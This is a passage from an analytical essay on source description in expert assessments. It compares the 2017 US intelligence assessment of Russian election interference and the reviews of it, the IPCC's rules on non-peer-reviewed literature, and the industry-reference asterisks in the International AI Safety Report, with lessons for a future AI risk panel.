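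Much of the public comment on how the rules work in practice comes from people who sell tools or training. Authentic8's *Silo Citation* (2026), a datasheet for a browser extension, counts 11 citation formats for different types of source. It describes the work before the extension as "entirely manual", because general reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote don't support the formats. The company has an interest in making the job sound tedious, but learning 11 formats is still a burden.

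The extension extracts a source's details from a web page and formats them in two clicks. That saves time on authors and dates, but somebody still has to judge whether a think tank's mission affects its research. An analyst in a hurry could easily write a stock phrase instead.

Agencies use open sources heavily. *Eliot Jardines on OSINT's Role in National Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports ODNI figures that Jardines cited when arguing for more funding. Open-source intelligence informs at least 20 percent of the citations in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and receives about 0.5 percent of the intelligence budget. The 20 percent figure measures how often analysts cite open sources, regardless of whether the source descriptors are good or empty. The OSINT Foundation is developing a professional certification based on the agencies' standards, which might improve the descriptors.

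Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has to follow ICS 206-01. Wright and Ysart (2026), in *From Guidance to Proof*, point out that the United States has no single standard for open-source work that covers all professions and lets independent assessors check compliance. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide to online investigations from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, is in their view strong on method, but it has no complete system for certifying investigators or auditing organizations. An AI panel that adopted the American rules would therefore have to find its own reviewers to check whether its descriptors were accurate.

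## A disputed test: the 2017 US assessment of Russian election interference

Reviewers can disagree about a report's sourcing even after reading the same secret documents. A Senate committee, the CIA and Republican staff of a House committee have each reviewed a January 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. All three accepted most of it. They disagreed about one judgement, that President Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and about whether the analysts had treated the source behind it properly.

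### What the agencies judged and what readers saw

President Obama requested the assessment on 6 December 2016, four weeks after Trump's victory, and wanted it before he left office on 20 January. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, judged that Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election through hacking, leaks and propaganda. They had high confidence that he aimed to undermine public faith in American democracy and to damage Trump's opponent, Hillary Clinton. They also judged that he "aspired" to help Trump win, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

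The assessment exists in three versions, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2020). The most secret was a memorandum to the president dated 30 December 2016. A less restricted classified version followed on 5 January 2017, and a public one the next day.

The memorandum gave readers extensive sourcing. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) counts 173 reports from the three agencies and 74 open-source citations. The analysts also attached a "Scope and Sourcing" note, which served as a source summary statement.

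The public received the same judgement about Putin's aspiration and the same confidence levels, but not the intelligence reports behind them, which was in line with ICD 206's clause on public release. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) quotes the judgement and the confidence levels. The public could see that the NSA was less confident than the CIA and the FBI, but not that NSA analysts were worried about a "limited source base" and a lack of corroboration.

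The public version also lost some caveats. It included a DHS assessment that the types of election systems the Russians had targeted were not involved in counting votes. DHS had asked in an email that the statement also mention gaps in the intelligence and ongoing forensic investigations. Senator Ron Wyden pointed out in comments attached to the Senate report that the public version mentioned neither.

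### The clause behind "aspired"

The judgement on Putin's aspiration depended mainly on one highly classified CIA report. The CIA had collected the information in July 2016, but its director, John Brennan, restricted access so tightly that most contributors to the assessment first saw it on 19 December, at their only in-person meeting to go through the draft.

Racket News' *Russiagate Explained*, a commentary that sides with the House staff, reproduces the passage. The passage describes when Putin decided to leak emails stolen from the Democratic Party, and refers in passing to Trump as the candidate "whose victory Putin was counting on". A senior CIA operations officer said that "five people read it five ways". Counting on a victory can mean wanting it or only expecting it. The House staff suggested that Putin might have expected Trump to win the nomination at the Republican convention in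 July 2016.

Nobody was sure how the information had been acquired either. The analysts disclosed at least some of this doubt. *How Obama Admin Turned Unverifiable Report Into Russiagate Dynamite* (2025), a RealClearInvestigations article hostile to the assessment, reports that the analysts noted it was "not explicitly clear" how the information was obtained. The dispute is therefore partly about whether they disclosed enough.

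### What the reviewers examined and found

The Senate committee was led by a Republican chairman and a Democratic vice chairman. Its staff read the source documents for the most secret version of the assessment and held 25 interviews and hearings with more than 40 intelligence officers. The committee reported no significant problems with the analytic methods. It thought the evidence that Russia preferred Trump was adequate, because the analysts had used public comments by Russian leaders and Russian state media as well as secret reporting. It also found that the agencies had debated their confidence levels openly and that both levels were reasonable.

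The committee's criticisms of the sourcing were about particular documents. One FBI report cited in the assessment was missing from the files the committee received, and three of the four FBI reports on earlier Russian operations were so heavily redacted that they supported very little. For another footnote, the FBI supplied the wrong memorandum in March 2017 and did not produce the right one until January 2018. These problems did not change the committee's view of the main judgements, but they meant that a complete endnote did not always lead a reviewer to usable evidence.

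The committee also criticized an annex on RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that analysts had written in 2012 and not updated. The analysts cited the market research company Nielsen for the claim that RT's audience had grown by 40 percent in a year, faster than any other international news channel in the United States. The committee said the figure measured only YouTube views. A descriptor of a few words would have prevented the misunderstanding, and the age of the figures was reason enough under ICD 206 to write one.

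John Ratcliffe, Trump's appointee as CIA director, ordered the agency's review in May 2025. The agency's analytic directorate carried it out without consulting the other agencies, and the review is dated 26 June. The reviewers called the overall assessment "defensible" and much of its method robust. They did not dispute the credibility of the central report. They also checked the raw intelligence and found that the analysts' reading of the ambiguous clause fitted it best.

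The reviewers objected to the high confidence level. An annex to the assessment explained that high confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources, but the analysts had emphasized only one report for the "aspired" judgement. The reviewers thought the NSA's moderate confidence was closer to the standards in ICD 203, and that the analysts "probably should have more clearly addressed the uncertainty" about how the information was acquired. They also found that the analysts had omitted credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. In one case, the analysts had cited part of a report for another judgement but left out the part that conflicted with the "aspired" judgement.

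The analysts had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to agree on it with colleagues. The CIA's reviewers thought that, because of the rush, everyone had focused on precise wording and sourcing rather than on larger changes to the argument. A report can therefore cite its sources carefully even when its argument needs more work.

Republican staff prepared the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025) at the direction of Devin Nunes, then the committee's chairman. They began in 2017, and ODNI dates the finished report to September 2020. It remained at the CIA until Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, declassified it on 22 July 2025. The staff reviewed all the raw reports that the previous director had identified as sources, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Background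 on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025).

Their first finding was that most of the assessment's judgements were sound. emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), a hostile critique, explains that the other seven findings criticised the judgement about Trump. The staff had no complaint about 12 of the 15 reports behind that judgement, but called the other three substandard. These were the report with the ambiguous clause, one from Ukraine that relied on an unknown sub-source, and one from an unknown source who said Russia preferred Republicans because they cared less about human rights. The staff said Brennan had ordered the CIA to issue all three over the objections of experienced officers.

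The staff concluded that the judgement broke six analytic standards, and Pentchoukov (2025) reports that one was the requirement to describe the quality and credibility of sources. They also accused the analysts of misusing a citation. According to the assessment, Russian leaders "never entirely abandoned hope" of defeating Clinton, but the staff found nothing about hopes or intentions in the intelligence cited for this claim. If the staff were right, a reader would have needed access to the source itself to find the problem, even if its descriptor had been perfect.

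### The dossier in the annex

The FBI also wanted the assessment to include reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. The reports, known as the Steele dossier, alleged that Trump had secret ties to the Kremlin. Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party had paid for the research through a law firm. CIA analysts objected that they knew too little about Steele's sources. After nine days of argument, the agencies agreed on 29 December to put a two-page summary in an annex to the most secret version, with a disclaimer that analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions.

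A CIA official told the Senate committee that the annex had "a big caveat" at the top saying the material was unverified. However, the committee found that the annex did not mention who had paid Steele, so readers could not tell that Trump's opponents had commissioned his work. The committee saw no evidence that the analysts knew of the work's political origins. ICD 206 lists motivation and possible bias among its factors, so the annex's source descriptor was clearly incomplete. The annex also cited a Mother Jones article of 31 October 2016, but Steele was the article's source, so it could not corroborate him.

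The House staff thought the annex should also have told readers that the FBI had dropped Steele "for being dishonest". *A Dossier Steal* (emptywheel, 2025) disputes that reason, quoting the Justice Department's inspector general, who traced the break to an FBI agent's questions to Steele about his contact with the press. Dishonesty would cast doubt on everything Steele had reported, whereas talking to journalists is mainly evidence of indiscretion. Two writers who agreed that the annex needed a descriptor could therefore have given readers very different impressions of him.

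Accounts also differ on whether the dossier influenced the assessment. James Clapper, who was Director of National Intelligence when the assessment was produced, told the Senate committee in 2018 that he did not think any footnote referred to the dossier. The committee agreed that the dossier supported none of the judgements. However, the CIA's reviewers found that, in the main text, the fourth bullet point supporting the "aspired" judgement referred readers to the annex.

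These accounts are compatible. The judgement was already in the draft that analysts discussed on 19 December, and the CIA's authors learned of the dossier only the next day, so they can't have derived the judgement from it. But a reader who found the dossier among the supporting points could reasonably have taken it for evidence. The annex could have served as background, like ICD 206's appended references, if nobody had listed it with the evidence.

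### Where the reviewers disagree, and the replies

| Point in dispute | Senate Intelligence Committee | CIA | House Intelligence Committee staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment as a whole | Sound | Defensible | Mostly sound |
| CIA report behind "aspired" | Part of an adequate body of evidence | Credible, but its origin needed a clearer explanation | Substandard |
| High confidence in "aspired" | Reasonable | Too high | Unjustified |
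| Evidence against "aspired" | No significant fault found | Analysts left some out | Analysts left out significant reports |
| Steele's material | Not used for any judgement | Wrongly presented as support | Wrongly included and poorly described |

The sharpest conflict over a source is between the CIA and the House staff, who examined the same report and disagreed about whether it was credible. Neither is neutral. The CIA was reviewing its own officers' work, though under a director who was publicly critical of them. The House report came from one party's staff and concerned a judgement that embarrassed that party's president. The Senate committee was bipartisan, which counts in its favour, but it had to trust the agencies to describe their most sensitive sources accurately.

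Some officials' public descriptions of these reviews went further than the reviews did. The Japan Times reported that Ratcliffe accused Obama-era officials of manipulating intelligence without mentioning that his own reviewers had backed the overall assessment. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, argued that Ratcliffe was encouraging people to rewrite history. Gabbard said the Obama administration had "manufactured" an assessment it knew to be false, although the House report's first finding was that most of the assessment was sound.

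Brennan and Clapper's New York Times essay, *Let's Set the Record Straight on Russia and 2016*, called the accusations of politicized intelligence and a conspiracy "patently false". The Washington Examiner's *Fact-checking Brennan and Clapper's false Russiagate narrative in New York Times op-ed* (2025) accused them of making misleading claims. Warner's *Statement of Vice Chairman Warner on DNI Gabbard's Release* (2025) called the House report partisan and said that publishing it endangered intelligence sources. The blogger at emptywheel objected that the House staff had assessed the evidence as it stood on 29 December 2016 and so ignored later support for the judgement. But that is the right date for deciding whether the analysts' confidence was justified when they wrote, even though later evidence can show that they were correct.

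Brennan's role is also in dispute. He told the Senate committee that the CIA had resisted the FBI's attempts to include Steele's material in the main assessment. But the CIA's reviewers quoted a note in which he wrote that the information "warrants inclusion in the report". He may have opposed using it in the main assessment but accepted it in an annex, so the note doesn't prove that he misled the committee. Prosecutors have since taken up the matter. CBS News' *Former CIA chief John Brennan subpoenaed in Florida "grand conspiracy" probe* reported that a Florida grand jury subpoenaed him in September 2026 as part of an investigation of Obama- and Biden-era officials. Deese (2026) reported in *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* that his lawyers expected charges in two cases.

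### A better descriptor and a lower confidence level

The descriptor for the central CIA report gave little detail. A fuller one might have read: "We rely mainly on one report. We consider it credible, but we do not know how the information about Putin's intentions was acquired, and our colleagues disagree about what the key clause means." That would have answered the CIA reviewers' complaint about transparency. It would also have made "high confidence" seem out of place, and someone might have lowered the confidence level before publication.

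A source descriptor would not have settled what Putin meant, because the officers who disagreed about the clause had its exact wording in front of them. A sourcing rule also could not determine how much confidence one credible but ambiguous report deserves, and the Senate committee thought that two answers were reasonable. But a descriptor lets readers see that there is a choice to make, which readers of the 2002 estimate could not see in Curveball's case.

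The Steele annex is a simpler case. It omitted who had paid for the work, which readers needed to know, and the analysts apparently didn't know either. A rule that requires a writer to describe a source's motives works only if the writer asks about them or if whoever supplies the material must disclose them. An AI panel that receives test results from a company would likewise have to ask who paid the testers.

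### Evidence on wider compliance

The CIA's reviewers praised the assessment for frequently attributing claims to sources, explicitly identifying gaps and clearly stating its confidence. They said that this rigour "exceeded that of most IC assessments". If they were right, most assessments from the US intelligence community (IC) are weaker in these respects than this one, which three sets of reviewers have criticized.

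This is weak evidence about compliance with ICD 206. The reviewers gave no figures, did not say which assessments they had compared, and were not scoring source descriptors separately. They also warned against treating the faults they found in one judgement as a sign of wider problems. ODNI's evaluation programme is better placed to measure how often analysts describe their sources properly. A useful measure would have to distinguish reports whose descriptors include what a reader needs from those, like the Steele annex, that merely contain descriptors.

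## The IPCC's rule on unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources

ICD 206 lets analysts cite almost any kind of source as long as they describe it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, instead refuses some kinds of source, requires its authors to check the rest, and doesn't mark which references have passed peer review. It adopted this approach in 2011. A false claim about Himalayan glaciers had embarrassed it, and the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, had urged it to flag sources that hadn't been peer-reviewed. An AI panel has more in common with the IPCC than with an intelligence agency, because it too writes for the public and depends on outside experts.

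The IPCC assesses other people's research and does none of its own. More than a thousand volunteer scientists do this work in three Working Groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it.

### How the 2035 date reached the 2007 report

The error was in the second group's volume of the Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments*, its 2010 review of the IPCC, reprints the passage. The IPCC authors wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. In the next sentence they contradicted this, writing that the glaciers' total area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. They cited "WWF, 2005", a report by the conservation group WWF.

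NoFrakkingConsensus' *IPCC Reliance on Grey Literature 30 Times Greater than UK Threshold* (2010), a post on a blog hostile to the IPCC, traces the date from the WWF report back to a magazine article, and from there to an interview with a single scientist. Science 2.0's *InterAcademy Council report urges fundamental reform*, also critical of the IPCC, dates the magazine story to 1999. The InterAcademy Council confirmed the reference to WWF but did not trace the claim further back, so the earlier steps depend on these two critics.

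If they are right, the claim passed from a scientist to a journalist, then to WWF and then to the IPCC, and looked better supported each time although nobody had added evidence. Readers in 2007 saw a citation to a recent report by a large organization, not to an interview from eight years earlier. Even a complete citation with an accurate "not peer-reviewed" label would not have revealed the interview. An author who followed ICD 206's preference for the most original source would have had to look for that interview.

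Several reviewers noticed problems, and the Council could check how the authors had handled their comments because the IPCC keeps both the comments and the replies. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft and did not criticize it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University pointed out the contradiction between the two sentences. The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" and did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram range, and cited measurements suggesting that these were expanding. The authors replied that they had been unable to obtain the papers. The Indian government, commenting on the draft summary for policymakers, asked for this "very drastic conclusion" to be referenced or deleted. The authors shortened and reworded that part of the summary, but the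 date stayed in the chapter.

Sir Peter Williams, a member of the Council's review committee, told governments that three of the 90,000 comments had identified the error, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010).

### How the IPCC accepted a flag and then dropped it

In 2007 the IPCC already required authors to assess the quality of any unpublished or non-peer-reviewed source, supply a copy, and list it in the references with a statement that it was not peer-reviewed. The InterAcademy Council thought this procedure adequate but found that authors did not always follow it. A search of the 2007 report turned up few sources with the required statement. The Council recommended that the IPCC enforce the procedure, give more specific guidance on evaluating these sources, specify which types were unacceptable, and ensure that unpublished and non-peer-reviewed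 literature was "appropriately flagged in the report".

Some respondents to the Council's questionnaire wanted the IPCC to use only peer-reviewed literature. The Council disagreed because this would exclude valuable information, such as large data sets, reports from farmers' cooperatives and figures from the International Energy Agency. It cited an analysis of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 report, which found that peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 percent of the references in Working Group I, 59 percent in Working Group II and 36 percent in Working Group III, which studies ways to limit climate change.

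At first the IPCC seemed likely to adopt the flag. In comments published that September, its leaders said the Working Groups would consider how to do it (IPCC 2010). Working Group III had already started to ask authors three things about each non-journal source: why they had cited it, who had commissioned it, and what kind of review it had received. The answers would have been a good basis for source descriptors. But for the group's report on renewable energy, they went to the Review Editors, who check how authors handle reviewers' comments, and there was no plan to show them to readers.

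In October 2010 the member governments, meeting in Busan, agreed with the Council's recommendation. Thomas Stocker, co-chair of Working Group I, said the IPCC could mark such sources with electronic flags in the PDF or extra lines in the text. Several delegates defended grey literature. The Americans said that some of it is reviewed as rigorously as journal articles, and Mali's delegate thought the IPCC might be using too little of it, particularly on developing countries.

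A task group then advised against the flag in a proposal that the IPCC (2011) circulated in April. The group called flagging impractical because the line between peer-reviewed and other work is not always clear. Some international institutes review their reports thoroughly, and some journal articles are lower in quality than those reports. The group also warned that flagging thousands of titles would take resources and lead to misjudgements.

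The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011) records that delegates in Abu Dhabi agreed the following month not to flag grey literature and to concentrate on the quality of all sources. In its formal decision, the IPCC (2011) quoted the Council's recommendation and then adopted a procedure without a flag. The new text puts all sources in the reference section, so the IPCC also dropped the statement that its old rule had required. The IPCC's later summary of the reforms is easy to misread as saying that it accepted the advice on literature, because it listed that advice among the recommendations it had "addressed".

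The task group had a good argument against a binary flag. Paul Edwards likewise notes in *Peer Review*, a chapter on the IPCC, that peer review varies in quality and has no universal standards. But the argument doesn't apply to a short note on who reviewed a source and how. Working Group III was already collecting that information.

The extra work was probably manageable too. Reason's *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Loose Relationship with Peer-Reviewed Science* describes an audit of the 2007 report by 43 volunteers recruited by a critic of the IPCC. They classified 5,587 of the report's 18,531 references, or 30 percent, as not peer-reviewed. Spending five minutes on a note for each would have taken about 466 hours, or roughly an hour for each of the 450 or so lead authors. Finding out how a source had been reviewed could take much longer, but the authors were already supposed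 to assess each source's quality.

### The procedure in force

The rule's May 2011 wording was still in force in March 2026. The IPCC (2018) prints it as Annex 2 of its procedures for preparing reports. The IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026) lists amendments from the last assessment cycle, none of which concerns literature. According to the IPCC, governments meeting in Bangkok in March 2026 discussed a general review of the rules but left it to future sessions.

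Authors must give priority to peer-reviewed literature where available, and each chapter team should review the "quality and validity" of every source before using it. The same rules apply to papers still going through a journal's publication process. Authors must provide an English abstract or summary for any source in another language.

If a source is not publicly or commercially available, the authors must also send the full reference and a copy to the technical staff of their Working Group. The Working Group's co-chairs give the copy to any reviewer who asks during the review. After publication, the IPCC's secretariat stores it in case someone later reports an error. The task group had wanted to put these copies online for readers, but the final text leaves this out.

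Annex 2 sets no time limit on storage, whereas agencies under ICD 206 may discard most records after a year. But ICD 206 also covers web pages that may change, while Annex 2 requires no copy of anything already public. A company could rewrite its account of a test the day after an author cited it, and the IPCC might have no record of the original.

IPCC rules deal better than ICD 206 with errors found after publication. The IPCC's error protocol, adopted at the same 2011 meeting, covers factual mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It does not allow changes that add later research or reopen a difference of opinion. The 2035 date would have qualified because papers casting doubt on it were available before publication.

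Annex 2 also lists blogs, social networking sites, broadcast media and personal communications of scientific results as "not acceptable" sources. Newspapers and magazines are "in general" not valid sources of scientific information. Many respondents to the Council's questionnaire had also objected to press releases, proprietary data and reports by advocacy groups, but the IPCC did not put these on the list. Authors may use reports from governments, industry, research institutions and "other organizations".

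The WWF report would therefore still be admissible. The annex discourages authors from citing the magazine article directly, but it doesn't stop them from citing an organization that repeated it. The only protection is the duty to check each source, which authors already had in 2007.

Before the Bangkok meeting ended, the IPCC (2026) collected governments' suggestions for changing the rules. Russia wanted to keep the priority for peer-reviewed literature, while India, Panama and Saudi Arabia wanted to make it easier to include credible literature from developing countries, even if it was not peer-reviewed. None of the suggestions about literature would bring back the flag. Several governments asked for rules on AI, which Annex 2 does not mention, and Russia called references to AI in IPCC reports unacceptable.

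### What the rule would exclude from an AI report

If an AI panel adopted Annex 2 unchanged, it could use most system cards and preprints but would have to exclude much of what researchers and companies publish informally.

| Evidence about AI | Treatment under the IPCC's rule |
|---|---|
| Journal article | Preferred |
| Preprint | Allowed if the authors have checked it |
| System card or company technical report | Allowed as an industry report, after the same check |
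| Company press release | Not mentioned, so the authors would have to decide |
| Blog post by a company or an independent researcher | Excluded |
| Social media post, such as a video of a chatbot giving dangerous advice | Excluded |
| Television or radio interview with a developer, and probably a podcast | Excluded |
| Newspaper investigation of an AI incident | Generally excluded as scientific information, though it might support a statement that the incident happened |
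| Test result that a developer passes on by phone or email | Excluded as a personal communication |
| Full report of an unpublished evaluation | Allowed if the authors send in a copy and reviewers can read it |

Reference 47, cited for the claim that chatbots help novices with dangerous laboratory work, might have been any of four sources. The IPCC could cite the journal trial and, after checking it, the preprint, but would have to leave out the video and the company's blog post. Omitting the video would matter very little because it was the weakest of the four.

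The blog post is harder to judge. The panel could cite the same two paragraphs if the company had printed them in a system card, although the evidence would be no better. The rule depends on where a source appears, which is a poor guide to quality in AI research because some blog posts include full methods and data, while some system cards contain only a score.

The loss is greatest for models that are not yet public. Only the developer and anyone it invites can test such a model. If the developer reports a dangerous ability only in a blog post, no outsider can repeat the test and send the result to a journal. Climate researchers rarely have this problem, because if one group describes a glacier on its blog, another can usually go and measure it.

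The panel could recover some of this evidence. Annex 2 allows unpublished documents, so the authors could invite the company to send a full report of the test. The company would have to accept that any reviewer might read the report. A company willing to share its results only with the authors, in confidence, would probably refuse.

On the other hand, the rule would save a panel a lot of work, because its authors wouldn't have to assess thousands of posts or defend their choice among them. It might also encourage people to write up their results properly. In Busan, the American delegates argued that the IPCC should show scientists that it values the effort they put into publishing. Such encouragement would probably work better on academics, whose careers depend on publications, than on companies.

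### Excluding a source or describing it

When a panel excludes a source, readers don't find out. If a report on AI risk doesn't mention a danger, they can't tell whether nobody has found evidence of it or the only evidence was in a blog post. If the panel included the source with a descriptor, readers would see both the claim and the reasons to doubt it.

But a claim can spread without its descriptor. An official may copy a striking date into a speech and omit the caveat. A panel can prevent this by leaving the date out of its report, so exclusion is safer when a claim is memorable and almost certainly worthless.

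Requiring the authors to describe their source might also have kept the glacier date out of the report. If they had had to write "WWF took this date from a magazine interview with one scientist in 1999, and we have not found a study that supports it", they would probably have deleted the passage. But they could have written that only after tracing the claim. Without tracing it, they might have written "report by an international conservation organization", which is accurate and would have left the date in place. A panel has to find out where its information came from whether it excludes weak sources or describes them.

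An AI panel could use both methods, refusing anonymous posts and second-hand accounts of test results, and asking developers for a full report on any result they have published only on a blog. If a developer declined, the panel could still cite the blog post and mention the refusal in the descriptor.

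## The International AI Safety Report and its asterisk

The International AI Safety Report is a rough counterpart for AI risk to the IPCC's assessments, and it labels one type of source. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments agreed to commission a shared account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it might be. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. More than 30 people wrote the report, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft.

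Like the IPCC's reports, the International AI Safety Report summarizes other people's research and recommends no policies. But it cites many sources that the IPCC's rules would exclude, such as company blog posts. Its references range from articles in *Nature* to a web page announcing a new version of an image generator. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a British security institute's briefing on the report, counts 1,451 references in 220 pages, so an adviser who spent one minute on each would need about 24 hours.

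The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk after the number of any reference that comes from the AI industry. The asterisk appears in both the text and the reference list, so a reader who sees "(33*)" beside a claim can tell that the source is from industry without looking it up.

### The definition, and how it changed

The asterisk marks "industry-affiliated references", which are papers that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. The definition is at the head of the reference list, on page 157, although the first marked references appear in a table on page 18.

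The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), used the asterisk for reports published by a for-profit AI company and for preprints on which "at least 50%" of the authors worked for one. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a short update issued in October 2025 and subtitled *First Key Update*, also limited the authorship test to preprints. The 2026 definition has no such limit, so it should also cover a journal article written mostly by company staff. However, a preprint with exactly half its authors in industry qualified in 2025 and no longer does.

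The 2025 note also warned that the marking was based only on the affiliations printed in each publication and should not be considered exhaustive. The 2026 definition omits these warnings. The 2025 note described the marking as "for informational purposes only" and gave no fuller reason for it. The likely reason is that AI companies have a financial stake in what people believe about their products. The asterisk seems to have attracted little public comment.

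The asterisk doesn't cover companies' role as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 report, which cites documents from all five. The writers had full discretion over the text. The UK government, which supported the project, said of the first edition that industry and governments had no influence over its content. The acknowledgements name the reviewers, but a reader can't tell whether a company commented on a passage about its own test.

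### What a reader can and can't learn from the mark

The asterisk is most useful when several references support one claim. The 2026 report states that hackers linked to governments use AI to improve their attacks, and cites "392\*, 393\*, 394\*, 453\*". A reader can see at once that all the cited evidence comes from the industry. For a software flaw that a Google AI agent found, the report cites "469\*, 470", so the reader knows they can check a source outside the company. The asterisk adds one character per reference, which is far less work than the IPCC feared when it rejected a flag for grey literature.

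The asterisk leaves out most of what a source descriptor would cover. It isn't meant to show whether anyone has peer-reviewed the work, so a reference without one may be an article in *Science* or a preprint that nobody has checked.

The asterisk also doesn't show who ran a test. A company's system card gets one even if the result cited came from outside testers. The October update cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That evaluation has no asterisk, which follows the definition because METR is not a company, but readers may still want to know what access OpenAI gave METR and on what terms.

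Whether outsiders can check a result depends heavily on their access to the model. In the 2026 list, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2 both have asterisks. Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K2 and repeat the tests, but outsiders can use GPT-5 only through OpenAI's service, on OpenAI's terms. The asterisk is also the same whether a company has published its test questions and data or only a score.

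The definition is based on authorship rather than funding, so a study by university researchers would have no asterisk even if a company paid for it. It also leaves "AI company" undefined. The International AI Safety Report marks a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and another by IBM and the polling firm Morning Consult, so it evidently uses the term broadly.

That breadth matters because these companies have different interests. A developer might play down the misuse of its own model. A cybersecurity firm gains if customers think attacks are getting worse, and a consultancy that advises on adopting AI gains if adoption seems to be going well. A reader who sees an asterisk should be suspicious of all three, but can't tell from it which way each might be biased. The label "government publication" had the same weakness in the invented wheat report.

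### Sorting the references by type

The asterisk divides the references into two groups, and the larger, unmarked group is very mixed, as the table below shows for two samples. One is the first 150 references in the 2026 report, which mostly support its opening chapter on how AI works and what it can do. The other is the 20 references numbered 113 to 132 in the October update, which support its passage on cyberattacks.

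The counts are based on the publisher or venue given in the reference list. If the list names a company as publisher, the item counts as a company document, even when the link leads to a preprint server. An item in a journal counts as a journal publication, even if it is a news story.

| Type of source | 2026 report, first 150 | With asterisk | October update, cyberattacks | With asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
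| Preprint | 74 | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Journal article, conference paper or book | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Company document | 24 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Document from a government, university, think tank or other nonprofit | 11 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 57 | 20 | 3 |

Preprints make up about half of the first sample. Journal articles, conference papers and books make up 27 percent. In the IPCC's 2001 report, the volume with the lowest share of peer-reviewed journal articles had 36 percent. The comparison is rough, partly because computer scientists publish much of their best peer-reviewed work at conferences.

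The cyberattack passage relies even less on reviewed research, with only two of its 20 sources published in a journal or at a conference. Six came from government or European Union bodies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Europol, the EU's police agency. These bodies may have seen secret evidence that academics have not, but readers can't check it. The 17 references without an asterisk include two reviewed publications, six preprints and two company documents that should have been marked. A reader who took a missing asterisk to mean "independent, peer-reviewed research" would be wrong most of the time.

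The reliance on industry varies by subject. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites 92 different works in its section on cyberattacks and marks 32 of them (35 percent) with an asterisk. In the section on biological and chemical risks, it marks 18 of 81 (22 percent). The difference makes sense because hackers' misuse of AI models is mostly visible only to the companies that run them, while university scientists can study AI tools for designing proteins without a company's help.

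These shares count references and don't measure how much each one influenced the report's conclusions. One company's test can matter more to a conclusion than twenty background papers. The biology section has an example of this, which a reader would miss by looking only at how few asterisks the section has.

### Missing and misplaced asterisks

None of the 41 journal articles, conference papers and books in the first sample has an asterisk, although company staff wrote most or all of at least nine of them. One is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading AI models. Another is the *Nature* article on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of molecules. Its authors came mainly from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. The asterisks in the text match those in the list, so the omissions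 don't look like printing errors.

After changing the definition, the writers probably kept applying the 2025 rule, which checked authorship only for preprints. Some neighbouring references fit this explanation well. For the idea of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, the report cites "63, 64\*". Reference 63 is a conference paper from OpenAI, and reference 64 is a preprint from Anthropic.

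| Reference in the 2026 list | Who wrote it | Version cited | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26: PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots | Mostly Google staff | Conference paper | No |
| 27: AlphaFold 3 | Mostly staff of Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | Journal article | No |
| 43: "Attention Is All You Need" | Mostly Google staff | Conference paper | No |
| 49: Conformer, a model for recognizing speech | Google staff | Conference paper | No |
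| 63: Training on human ratings | Mostly OpenAI staff | Conference paper | No |
| 64: Training on human ratings | Mostly Anthropic staff | Preprint | Yes |
| 47: "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", on recognizing images | Google staff | Preprint | Yes |
| 36: OpenScholar, a tool for searching scientific papers | Mostly the University of Washington and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI | Preprint | Yes |
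| 101: OLMo 2, a language model | Mostly the Allen Institute for AI | Preprint | No |
| 24: Octo, a model for controlling robots | Mostly the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University | Preprint | Yes |

The image-recognition paper shows how arbitrary the result can be. It also appeared at a conference, and Bengio cited that version in the first edition. If the writers had cited it again in 2026, the paper would presumably have lost its asterisk, although the authors and findings are the same in both versions.

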